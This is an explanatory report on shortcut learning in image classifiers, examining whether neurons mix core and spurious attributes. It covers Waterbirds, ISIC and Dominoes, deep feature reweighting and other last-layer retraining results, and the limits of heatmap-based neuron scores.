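# Do neurons in image classifiers mix the object with the shortcut, and can changes to the last layer separate them?

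## What are core and spurious attributes, and what does it mean for a neuron to mix them?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". It learns from labelled examples to use whatever in the pictures helps predict the label, including things that have nothing to do with what the label means. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, the water helps predict the label, but a classifier that relies on it will misclassify a duck in a wood. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from real data. Most pictures labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, also show flowers, and networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal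 tokens specific to each hospital.

Researchers call such a clue a shortcut or a *spurious attribute*, meaning a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not define it. The property that does define the label, such as the kind of bird, is the *core attribute*. Both terms describe pictures, and it is harder to say whether the network's neurons, the individual numbers it computes, keep the two attributes separate. Two kinds of repair depend on whether they do. One gives the neurons new weights, and the other switches some of them off.

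### From picture to score

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, describe a classifier as two parts in sequence. The encoder turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers *z*₁, …, *z*<sub>d</sub>. The last layer then takes a weighted sum of them. With two classes one sum is enough:

score(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*z*₂(*x*) + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*z*<sub>d</sub>(*x*)

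A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one means "landbird"; *b* is a constant. With more classes, each class has its own weights, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In most of this work, a neuron is one of the *z*'s. ResNet-18, a small and common convolutional network, has 512 of them. Its final convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps, each a coarse grid of values for how strongly some pattern is present at each position. Global average pooling then averages each grid into one number, which reflects how much of the pattern the picture contained but not where it was.

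Neuron *i* adds *w*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub> to the score. Switching the neuron off means setting *w*<sub>i</sub> to zero, which removes its entire contribution. Last-layer retraining leaves the *z*'s unchanged and refits all the *w*'s on held-out images. Kirichenko and colleagues' version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses held-out data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Papers use the word "feature" for both properties of a picture and neurons. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026), for example, uses it for properties in the phrase "core features" and for neurons in "output features". To avoid confusion, this report uses "attribute" for the first meaning and "neuron" for the second.

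### Waterbirds, and how to score a classifier on it

The most widely used test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

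A *group* is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *minority groups*, which break the usual pairing of bird and background. A classifier that used the background alone would get 95% of the training pictures right and every minority picture wrong. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method of minimising the average loss over the training set. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

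The average hides the failure partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 training images, so even a 40% error rate among them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. Le and colleagues, who count every test image equally, report an average accuracy of 88% and a worst-group accuracy of 63% for the same type of network. Most of the gap between their average and that of Sagawa and colleagues probably comes from the weighting.

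Percentages from different papers are often not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name, because other conventions also vary. In an earlier paper, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) define the "worst group" as the one where the standardly trained model did worst. They keep using that group after the repair, even if the repaired model does worse on another. Chew and Wang average over the minority groups, and they use a rebuilt version of Waterbirds with 9,472 training images.

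### Skin lesions and dominoes

Unlike Waterbirds, which is artificial, the second recurring dataset comes from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured patches, which are colour calibration charts, in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), at least some of the patches come from a study of moles in children in which investigators placed large coloured patches beside healthy lesions. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, had already used the patches to test whether a network can be made to ignore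 a shortcut, and later papers reuse their code and patch outlines. A classifier that takes a patch as a sign of health may call a cancer benign when there is a patch beside it.

The ISIC shortcut differs from the Waterbirds one in two ways. First, it is one-sided. Every training image with a patch is benign, but images without a patch can be either benign or malignant, and in Le and colleagues' training set about one in five of them is malignant. Second, the archive has no photographs of malignant lesions with patches. Experimenters create this group by pasting patches into images, so any accuracy reported for it is measured on edited images. Nauta and colleagues noticed that some pasted patches covered part of the lesion. They removed those images by hand, which left 361 of their 492 malignant test images, though the full set gave much the same results.

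The training sizes for Waterbirds below are those of Kirichenko and colleagues; the other figures are from Le and colleagues' 2025 paper.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
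| ISIC | benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | malignant, patch | 0 | 821 (patch pasted in) |

Dominoes is the most artificial of the three datasets and the easiest to experiment on. The top half of each image shows a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut, and the bottom half shows a photograph of an object, which defines the label. Kirichenko and colleagues use a two-class version, with the digits 0 and 1 above cars and trucks, and set the digit to agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. Chew and Wang use ten digits and ten kinds of object. Each kind of object appears 4,180 times with its usual digit and 24 times with each of the other nine. Because the attributes occupy separate halves, an experimenter can replace one without changing the other.

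In all three datasets, the core and spurious attributes lie in different parts of the picture, but many other shortcuts share a region with the core attribute. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, and both are visible in the same face. Even where the regions are separate, a region is only a proxy for an attribute. A neuron may respond to the pixels of the bird and still have the same value for a gull and a sparrow, in which case its value gives no information about the core attribute.

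### Three claims that share the word "entangled"

A neuron is *mixed* if its value depends on both the core and the spurious attribute, meaning that the value changes when either one changes and everything else in the picture stays fixed. Correlation with both attributes is not enough. In the Waterbirds training set, a neuron that responded only to the bird would still have different average values on water and on land, because the mix of birds differs between the two backgrounds.

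For example, Le and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in their ISIC network that responded to the centre of the lesion when the picture contained only a lesion, but to the coloured patch when one was also present. They also found neurons that responded only to lesions, and others that responded to patches or to irrelevant areas such as the image border.

Most neurons in a real network probably change at least slightly when either attribute changes, so most would count as mixed under a strict reading of the definition. Any count of mixed neurons therefore depends on the threshold chosen for how large a change must be.

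Papers on shortcuts often call mixed neurons "entangled", but the word can easily be taken to mean two stronger claims. The first is that no weighted sum of neurons isolates the core attribute. A weighted sum of neurons is also called a *direction*, a term explained in *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) on interpreting vision networks. The second and strongest claim is that the encoder's output doesn't contain the core information, so no method could recover it from the *z*'s.

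Mixed neurons imply neither of the stronger claims. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why. If two neurons each carry a different attribute and the two axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both attributes. No information is lost, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. In this sense, whether a neuron is mixed depends on the choice of axes. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a real encoder resembles this example.

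If the core information is absent, no weighted sum can isolate it, but the information can also be present when no weighted sum can isolate it. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number *h* stores two independent yes-or-no properties. *h* is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither or both are. The best linear reading of *h* explains half the variance of each property, however rare the properties are. A simple nonlinear rule, which reads positive values as the first property and negative values as the second, errs only when both are present, which almost never happens if the properties are rare and independent. Waterbirds appear with water in over a thousand training images, so this kind of storage would work badly there. A linear classifier's failure to find the core attribute therefore doesn't show that the attribute is missing. Last-layer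 retraining still couldn't isolate the attribute in such a case, because the last layer can only take weighted sums.

A weighted sum can predict the core attribute in every group without isolating it. For example, a score that changes by five units when the bird changes and by one unit when the background changes can put every picture in the right class while still depending on the background. High worst-group accuracy is therefore evidence that some weighted sum predicts the core attribute in all groups, but not that any weighted sum ignores the shortcut. Low worst-group accuracy in a classifier with standard training establishes none of the three claims, because the fault may lie entirely in the last-layer weights that training happened to produce.

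Chew and Wang define entanglement for a single neuron, and argue from this that retraining the last layer faces a trade-off, because keeping a mixed neuron also keeps the shortcut, while suppressing the neuron loses core information. This is true of one neuron, but it does not follow for a sum over 512 neurons, where the shortcut's contributions through different neurons may cancel. The definition alone does not rule out this cancellation, though their experiments may still show that it does not happen in practice.

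### How a mixed neuron differs from other neurons with several meanings

Neurons that respond to more than one thing are well known outside the study of shortcuts. Olah and colleagues call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to "multiple unrelated inputs". Their example, from the vision network InceptionV1, is a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains how to test whether such a neuron tracks a property that cats and cars share. If the property were sleekness, for example, the neuron should also respond to pictures of snakes and ferrets, and in experiments of this kind it does not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons often sit in the same layer, and that in InceptionV1 the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. The share is therefore higher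 toward the end of the network, where the last layer gets its input.

A neuron that responds to both waterbirds and water fits the broad idea of polysemanticity, but the definition requires the two to be "unrelated", and they are closely related in the training data. Shi and colleagues distinguish polysemanticity from *mixed selectivity*, a term for neurons that respond to combinations of the variables in a task. This term arguably fits mixed neurons in a shortcut problem better.

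Cats and car fronts seldom appear in the same photograph, so a researcher who collects the pictures that most strongly activate the InceptionV1 neuron will see two separate kinds and know at once that something is odd. The same procedure on Waterbirds would mostly turn up waterbirds on water, whether the neuron responded to the bird, the water or both. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs pictures in which the bird and background don't match. The training set has 240 of these, and the researcher can also make them by altering other pictures.

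The pairing also affects what the last layer does with the neuron. Evidence of a cat and of a car counts towards different classes, so a neuron that confuses them lowers accuracy in ordinary training unless other neurons make up for it. In 95% of the waterbird pictures, bird and water count towards the same class. A neuron that adds the two together is a better predictor of the label on those pictures, and it lowers accuracy only in the small groups where the bird and background count towards different classes.

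## Why was retraining the last layer thought to be enough?

When a classifier fails on waterbirds photographed on land, the encoder may have kept too little information about the bird, or the last layer may give the background too much weight. Before 2022, many researchers blamed the encoder and changed how they trained the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues instead blamed the last layer, and showed that training a new one on an unchanged encoder could match the best whole-network methods of the time with a small fraction of the compute.

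### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

DFR needs a held-out set with a group label for every image. In its main version it runs as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the full training set with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the encoder. Run the held-out images through the encoder and save the neuron values, which for a ResNet-50 means 2,048 numbers per image.
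3. Rescale each neuron to have mean zero and standard deviation one on the held-out data.
4. Balance the groups by keeping every image of the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in each waterbird group and over 460 in each landbird group, so a balanced draw contains 532 images.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced images, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
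6. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the ten sets of weights.

With labels *y* of +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, step 5 chooses the weights that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−*y* · score(*x*))) + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*<sub>d</sub>|)

where the sum runs over the balanced images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues choose λ by fitting on half of the held-out set and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on all of it.

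An ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because about 500 images are too few to determine 2,048 weights. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. A weight of zero switches a neuron off, so DFR in its best-known form deletes some neurons as well as reweighting others. Averaging the ten fits partly undoes the deletion, since a neuron usually ends up with zero weight only if all ten drop it. For a larger dataset derived from ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues instead used an ℓ2 penalty, which adds up squared weights and shrinks them, usually without making them zero.

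The result also depends on which data is used to refit the last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is 88.3% with held-out data but 80.7% with a balanced part of the original training set. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this gap to the encoder having already fitted the minority images in the training set, so that their neuron values no longer resemble those of new images from the same group. To check this, they removed blond men, the minority group, from the encoder's CelebA training data and used them only to fit the last layer. Accuracy rose to 89.0%.

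### Does the encoder learn the bird anyway?

DFR can only work if the encoder represents the core attribute. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it does on Waterbirds by training ResNet-50s on several versions of the data. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training data | Original test images | Birds on grey |
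|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched pictures classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on those grey-background images. The result also holds when the task is to name the background and the bird is the shortcut. In that case, a network trained on perfectly matched pictures has a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

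Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This may explain why the same network does well on one test and badly on the other. In a mismatched picture, the bird would push the score the right way, but the background would outweigh it. The finding doesn't show whether single neurons are mixed, because a neuron that adds a bird term to a background term is mixed, and a weighted sum of such neurons is still additive.

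The Waterbirds result is weakened by the fact that the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. An ImageNet encoder never trained on Waterbirds reaches 88.7% after DFR fits its last layer, compared with 92.9% for one also trained on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet, DFR reaches only 53.9%. So most of what DFR recovers on Waterbirds was probably in the encoder before it was trained on images with the shortcut. CelebA is better evidence, because an encoder trained on it from scratch reaches 85.0% after DFR, up from 39.8% before, while an encoder trained only on ImageNet reaches 73.1% after DFR.

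Dominoes avoids the problem because Kirichenko and colleagues trained those networks from random weights. Besides the version with cars and trucks, they made one with coats and dresses in the lower half and one with the digits 7 and 9. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, all three networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. They then used balanced data to fit a logistic regression to the neuron values. It decoded the clothes and the lower digits with high accuracy but could not decode the cars and trucks. When the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, decoding came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three versions.

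The results at 100% correlation are weaker than they look, though. The lower half was also decoded in the same way from control networks trained on the upper digits alone. Accuracy on coats and dresses was 92.1%, comparable to the networks trained on whole images, even though the control networks' training included no clothes. Features for telling 0 from 1 apparently carry over to simple shapes. Training on the whole image clearly helped only for the pair of digits, with 99% accuracy against about 92% for the control. So at 100% correlation, only one of the three versions gives good evidence that the network learned the core attribute from the data. The evidence at 99% and 95% correlation is much stronger, since decoding there beat the control on all three.

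### The benchmark results

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of DFR with that of other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. The strongest of the other methods was Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst.

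| Benchmark | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, while DFR needs them only for the held-out set. But DFR fits weights to the held-out set, which group DRO uses only for tuning. DFR lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, as expected when a classifier stops using a clue that is right 95% of the time.

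I find another of their comparisons more telling than the table.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network with eight combinations of settings such as learning rate and data augmentation. Before DFR retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. Afterwards, it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. Most of the variation in accuracy therefore came from the last layers.

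Results on ImageNet were more modest. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture more than by shape, which researchers measure with pictures that combine the texture of one class with the shape of another. A standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting the last layer thus gave about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network, which suggests that the encoder was the limit here.

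### Does robust training produce a better encoder?

If the last layer is the main problem, methods such as group DRO should succeed because they learn a better last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by applying DFR to networks trained with several methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After DFR, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO no longer had an advantage. Across six datasets, no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two percentage points after DFR. The best group DRO networks also gained almost nothing from a new last layer, except on a satellite dataset where the held-out images were more recent than the training images.

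Architecture and pretraining made a larger difference. A ConvNeXt, a newer and larger convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after standard training and DFR. A similar network without any training on Waterbirds reached 94%. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of what an encoder learns.

By the end of 2022, the argument was that standard training already produces a good enough encoder and that the fault lies in the last layer's weights. A later experiment supports only part of this. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained different parts of the same network on different data. One version of Waterbirds had random backgrounds, and in the other the background matched the bird in almost every image. On test images with random backgrounds, a ResNet-18 trained on random backgrounds had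 an error rate of 2.1%, and one trained on matched backgrounds had an error rate of 18.2%. When only the last layer learned from random backgrounds, about a third of that increase remained, roughly five percentage points. The encoder had lost some of the information about the bird, or at least made it harder to use.

In the opposite combination, where the encoder learned from random backgrounds and only the last layer learned from matched ones, less than 1% of the increase appeared. A last layer trained on biased data did little harm unless the same bias had also shaped the encoder. These numbers do not translate directly into DFR results, because Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the parts side by side and measured average error, whereas DFR refits the last layer afterwards. They still suggest that the last layer is a convenient place to repair the failure but not its only cause.

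### Where the gain comes from

DFR uses balanced data, so it is not very surprising that it helps minority groups. But LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining the last layer could substantially improve worst-group accuracy even when the retraining data was a held-out part of the training set, with groups as unequal as before. They left the reason as an open question.

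*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) began with a two-part explanation. The first part was *neural collapse*, a tendency for the neuron values of all training images in a class to converge on the class average during long training. Majority groups dominate that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed values would be biased towards those groups. The values for held-out images do not collapse, so a new last layer trained on them would avoid the bias. The second part was that gradient descent, the usual fitting procedure, tends towards the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions, that classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

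Tests contradicted both parts of this explanation. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of neuron values within classes to the spread between class averages. This ratio should approach zero, but it did not on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. The retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, the correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3 for every group.

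They then tested whether group balance was the explanation. They defined the group ratio as the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group within each class, and varied it from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data. They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data at each stage constant, so that only the balance changed. For a fair comparison, they also gave the network with standard training alone the images that the other network kept for retraining. On Waterbirds, the first network trained on 100% of the data in one stage, while the second trained on 80% and was retrained on the other 20%.

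Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data, and it tended to hurt performance when they were less balanced. Without rebalancing, it failed to improve clearly on standard training on all four benchmarks. A transformer-based network about the same size as the ResNet-50 gave matching results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Hill and colleagues also report that worst-group accuracy after retraining correlates with worst-group accuracy after standard training, with an average coefficient above 0.9 for Waterbirds and CivilComments. They give a separate coefficient for each held-out ratio, and these range from 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds but from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. Since the held-out ratio is fixed within each coefficient, the correlation presumably reflects the balance of the original training data, which affects both accuracies.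 It therefore supports the explanation less strongly than the pattern of gains and losses does. If anything, it fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the encoder's training data also matter.

Group balance also explains why some methods seem to work without group labels. Class-balanced retraining equalises only the classes, but LaBonte and colleagues ran it on half of the Waterbirds validation set, where landbirds are split evenly between land and water. In the training set, only 5% of landbirds are on water. Most of the group balance therefore came from the held-out images. On CelebA and CivilComments, Hill and colleagues attribute the gain to a weak starting point, because the original networks were trained with a form of class balancing that lowers worst-group accuracy on those datasets.

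Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

exp(−γ*p*) / *n*

where *p* is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, *n* is the number of held-out images in that class, and γ is a setting to tune. With γ = 4, a waterbird on land with *p* = 0.10 counts about 30 times as much as a waterbird on water with *p* = 0.95. The images that the original network gets wrong come mostly from minority groups, so AFR balances the groups without knowing them. With γ = 0 it reduces to class-balanced retraining.

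### High accuracy with the background still in use

When the retraining data are balanced, the background alone no longer predicts the label, so a new last layer relies less on it. Hill and colleagues leave open how the new weights reduce this reliance. A DFR score also doesn't show the best that any last layer could do. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) transformed the neuron values before the fit to make them uncorrelated with equal variance. This raised DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. The bird was evidently easier to decode than it had appeared from standard DFR scores.

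The background also remains easy to decode. Izmailov and colleagues trained a last layer to predict the background of Waterbirds images instead of the bird, and it reached about 91% worst-group accuracy. A retrained bird classifier computes a weighted sum of neurons that still carry this information, so it may depend on the background despite its high accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much predictions still depended on the background after retraining, using ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad classes. They kept the object in each picture and replaced the background with other scenes, paintings or plain colours. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases when the last layer was fitted to ordinary pictures, and in 92.4% when it was fitted to pictures with random backgrounds. Retraining prevented about two fifths of these changes, but a new background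 still changed the prediction in about one case in thirteen.

They also report that the share of predictions matching the class of a random background fell from 14.8% to 11.2%, but this figure is harder to interpret. They describe it as excluding predictions that match the object, yet the original last layer was right on 86% of these pictures, which leaves slightly too few errors to make up 14.8%. If the count includes pictures whose object and background share a class, a classifier that ignored backgrounds would still match the background's class about 11% of the time. The test with replaced backgrounds does not have this problem, and it shows that the retrained last layer depends less on the background but still uses it. Whether different weights could remove the remaining influence depends on whether the background's contributions through mixed neurons can cancel.

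## How can one measure whether a neuron responds to the object, the shortcut or both?

The most direct test for a mixed neuron is to change one attribute of a picture while keeping the rest fixed, and measure how the neuron's value changes. This requires pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, which are easy to make for Dominoes but hard for most photographs. Researchers have therefore also used indirect evidence, such as heatmaps of which parts of a picture contributed to a neuron's value, or people's judgements of the pictures that activate it most. These methods can give conflicting results for the same neuron.

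### The s-score: how much of the heatmap lies on the shortcut

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way of making heatmaps. They mainly wanted to show which parts of a picture support a class, but GradCAM works for any number *y* that a network computes, including the value of one neuron. It starts from the feature maps *A*₁, …, *A*<sub>K</sub> of a convolutional layer, usually the last, and gives each map a weight:

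α<sub>k</sub> = average over all positions of ∂*y*/∂*A*<sub>k</sub>

The gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*<sub>k</sub> is the rate at which *y* changes when the map changes slightly at one position. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + … + α<sub>K</sub>*A*<sub>K</sub>)

Because of the ReLU, the heatmap shows only what raises *y*. It is also as coarse as the feature maps, which are usually 7 by 7 grids in a ResNet-18.

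After global average pooling, neuron *i* is the average of feature map *i* and doesn't depend on the other maps, so α is a positive constant for map *i* and zero for the rest. The heatmap is therefore the neuron's own feature map, rescaled. It shows where the map had high values, but the part of the image that caused them may be elsewhere, because each position in the last map of a ResNet-18 can draw on almost the whole image.

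Le and colleagues turn such heatmaps into a score for each neuron. For every picture, they need a mask that marks the spurious region, such as the coloured patch.

1. Compute the neuron's heatmap for a picture.
2. Keep the positions where the heatmap exceeds a threshold and discard the rest.
3. Divide the number of kept positions inside the mask by the number of all kept positions.
4. Average the result over *N* pictures.

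*s*<sub>i</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ (kept positions inside the spurious region / all kept positions)

The s-score runs from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues call scores below 0.2 low, scores above 0.7 high, and those in between mid-range. They regard high-scoring neurons as encoding the shortcut.

Suppose a neuron's heatmap has the values 8 and 6 at two positions on the patch, 5, 5, 1 and 1 at four positions on the lesion, and 0 elsewhere. With a threshold of 4, two of the four remaining positions are on the patch, so the picture scores 0.5. A threshold of 5.5 leaves only the patch and gives a score of 1, while a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.33. The same heatmap can count as mid-range or high depending on the threshold, and Le and colleagues don't state which one they used.

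### What can go wrong with an s-score

A neuron can average 0.5 by scoring 0.5 on every picture, or by scoring 1 on half of them and 0 on the other half. Le and colleagues looked at example heatmaps and found that mid-range neurons in their ISIC network respond to the lesion in some pictures and the patch in others. This matters for repair because a neuron that follows the lesion only when there is no patch provides no information about the lesion in malignant pictures with a patch, which is where the classifier fails. Publishing the spread of each neuron's scores across pictures, as well as the average, would distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

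The score also depends on how much of the picture the shortcut covers. A neuron whose heatmap lit up at random would score, on average, the share of the picture inside the mask. If the background fills 80% of a Waterbirds picture, that neuron would score about 0.8 and count as encoding the shortcut. If a patch fills 10% of an ISIC picture, it would score about 0.1 and count as low. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.7 therefore mean different things on the two datasets, and the scores aren't directly comparable.

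This casts doubt on one of Le and colleagues' explanations. They suggested that vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small tiles, scored low because their heatmaps are more spread out. That could explain a low score on ISIC, but on Waterbirds a spread-out heatmap should score high, and the average was only 0.14. Many heatmaps may have been empty after the ReLU, and an empty heatmap counts as zero.

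A picture without a patch also scores zero, whatever the neuron does. Le and colleagues write that they used 50 random training samples, but these can't be a plain random sample of the ISIC training set. Only 5,526 of the 13,411 training pictures have a patch, so 50 random ones would include about 21 with a patch, and even a neuron that responded only to patches would score about 0.41. The reported scores go up to 0.8, which requires at least 40 of the 50 pictures to have a patch. Presumably they drew the pictures mostly or only from those with a patch, or left the others out of the average.

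That is a sensible choice, but it limits what the scores measure. Every ISIC training picture with a patch shows a benign lesion, so the scores measure how neurons respond to benign lesions beside patches and give little or no information about how the same neurons respond to malignant lesions.

In an appendix, Le and colleagues concede that heatmaps show where a model is focusing but not what it has learned there. They give the example of a neuron with a low s-score. Its heatmap barely overlaps the patch but seems, to a human observer, to follow the patch's edge. A researcher who relied on the score would treat this neuron as harmless and keep it, although it probably depends on the shortcut. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that some mid-range scores may result from the limits of the heatmap method.

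### The attribution difference: bird pixels against background pixels

*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) uses a score that corrects for area, with heatmaps made by integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed this method to fix a problem with plain gradients (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017).

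The problem shows up in a network with a single input, *F*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient gives *x* no credit, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline *x*′, often a black image, and follows the straight line from there to the actual picture. For each pixel *p* it computes

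attribution of *p* = (*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*′<sub>p</sub>) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>p</sub> d*t*

which is the pixel's distance from the baseline times the average gradient along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and *x* gets an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline.

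Darbinyan and colleagues compute these attributions for each neuron, drop the signs, and subtract one average from another:

difference = (average |attribution| over bird pixels) − (average |attribution| over background pixels)

The neuron's score is the mean difference over the training set. Darbinyan and colleagues named the score "spuriousness", which is confusing because a *high* value means that the neuron responds more to the bird. The bird masks came from a segmentation program. Darbinyan and colleagues inspected the masks and found them close to ideal, except in rare cases where a mask included other birds in the background.

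If a picture has 100 pixels, 20 of bird and 80 of background, and the absolute attributions add up to 4 on the bird and 8 on the background, the averages per pixel are 0.2 and 0.1. The difference is +0.1, so by this measure the neuron leans towards the bird. But two thirds of the attribution lies on the background, so a score based on shares would put the neuron closer to the shortcut. Neither score is simply right, because the difference compares typical pixels, while a new background changes all 80 background pixels at once, and in that case the total may be the better guide.

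The difference also grows with the scale of the neuron. Suppose neuron A averages 0.5 on the bird and 0.3 on the background, and neuron B averages 0.1 on the bird and 0 on the background. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.1, so A ranks higher although only B ignores the background. This could matter when the ranking is used to decide which neurons to keep, as Darbinyan and colleagues did. Dividing each difference by the sum of the two averages would reverse the order, giving 0.25 for A and 1 for B. A score near zero is also ambiguous, since the neuron may depend equally on both regions or hardly on either.

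Integrated gradients itself causes some of the trouble. A pixel that equals the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so a black cormorant would get almost no attribution against a black baseline, even if the neuron depended heavily on its shape. Dropping the signs of the attributions can also inflate the background's score. If half the background raises a neuron's value and the other half lowers it equally, the unsigned attributions add up to a large score, though the background has no net effect.

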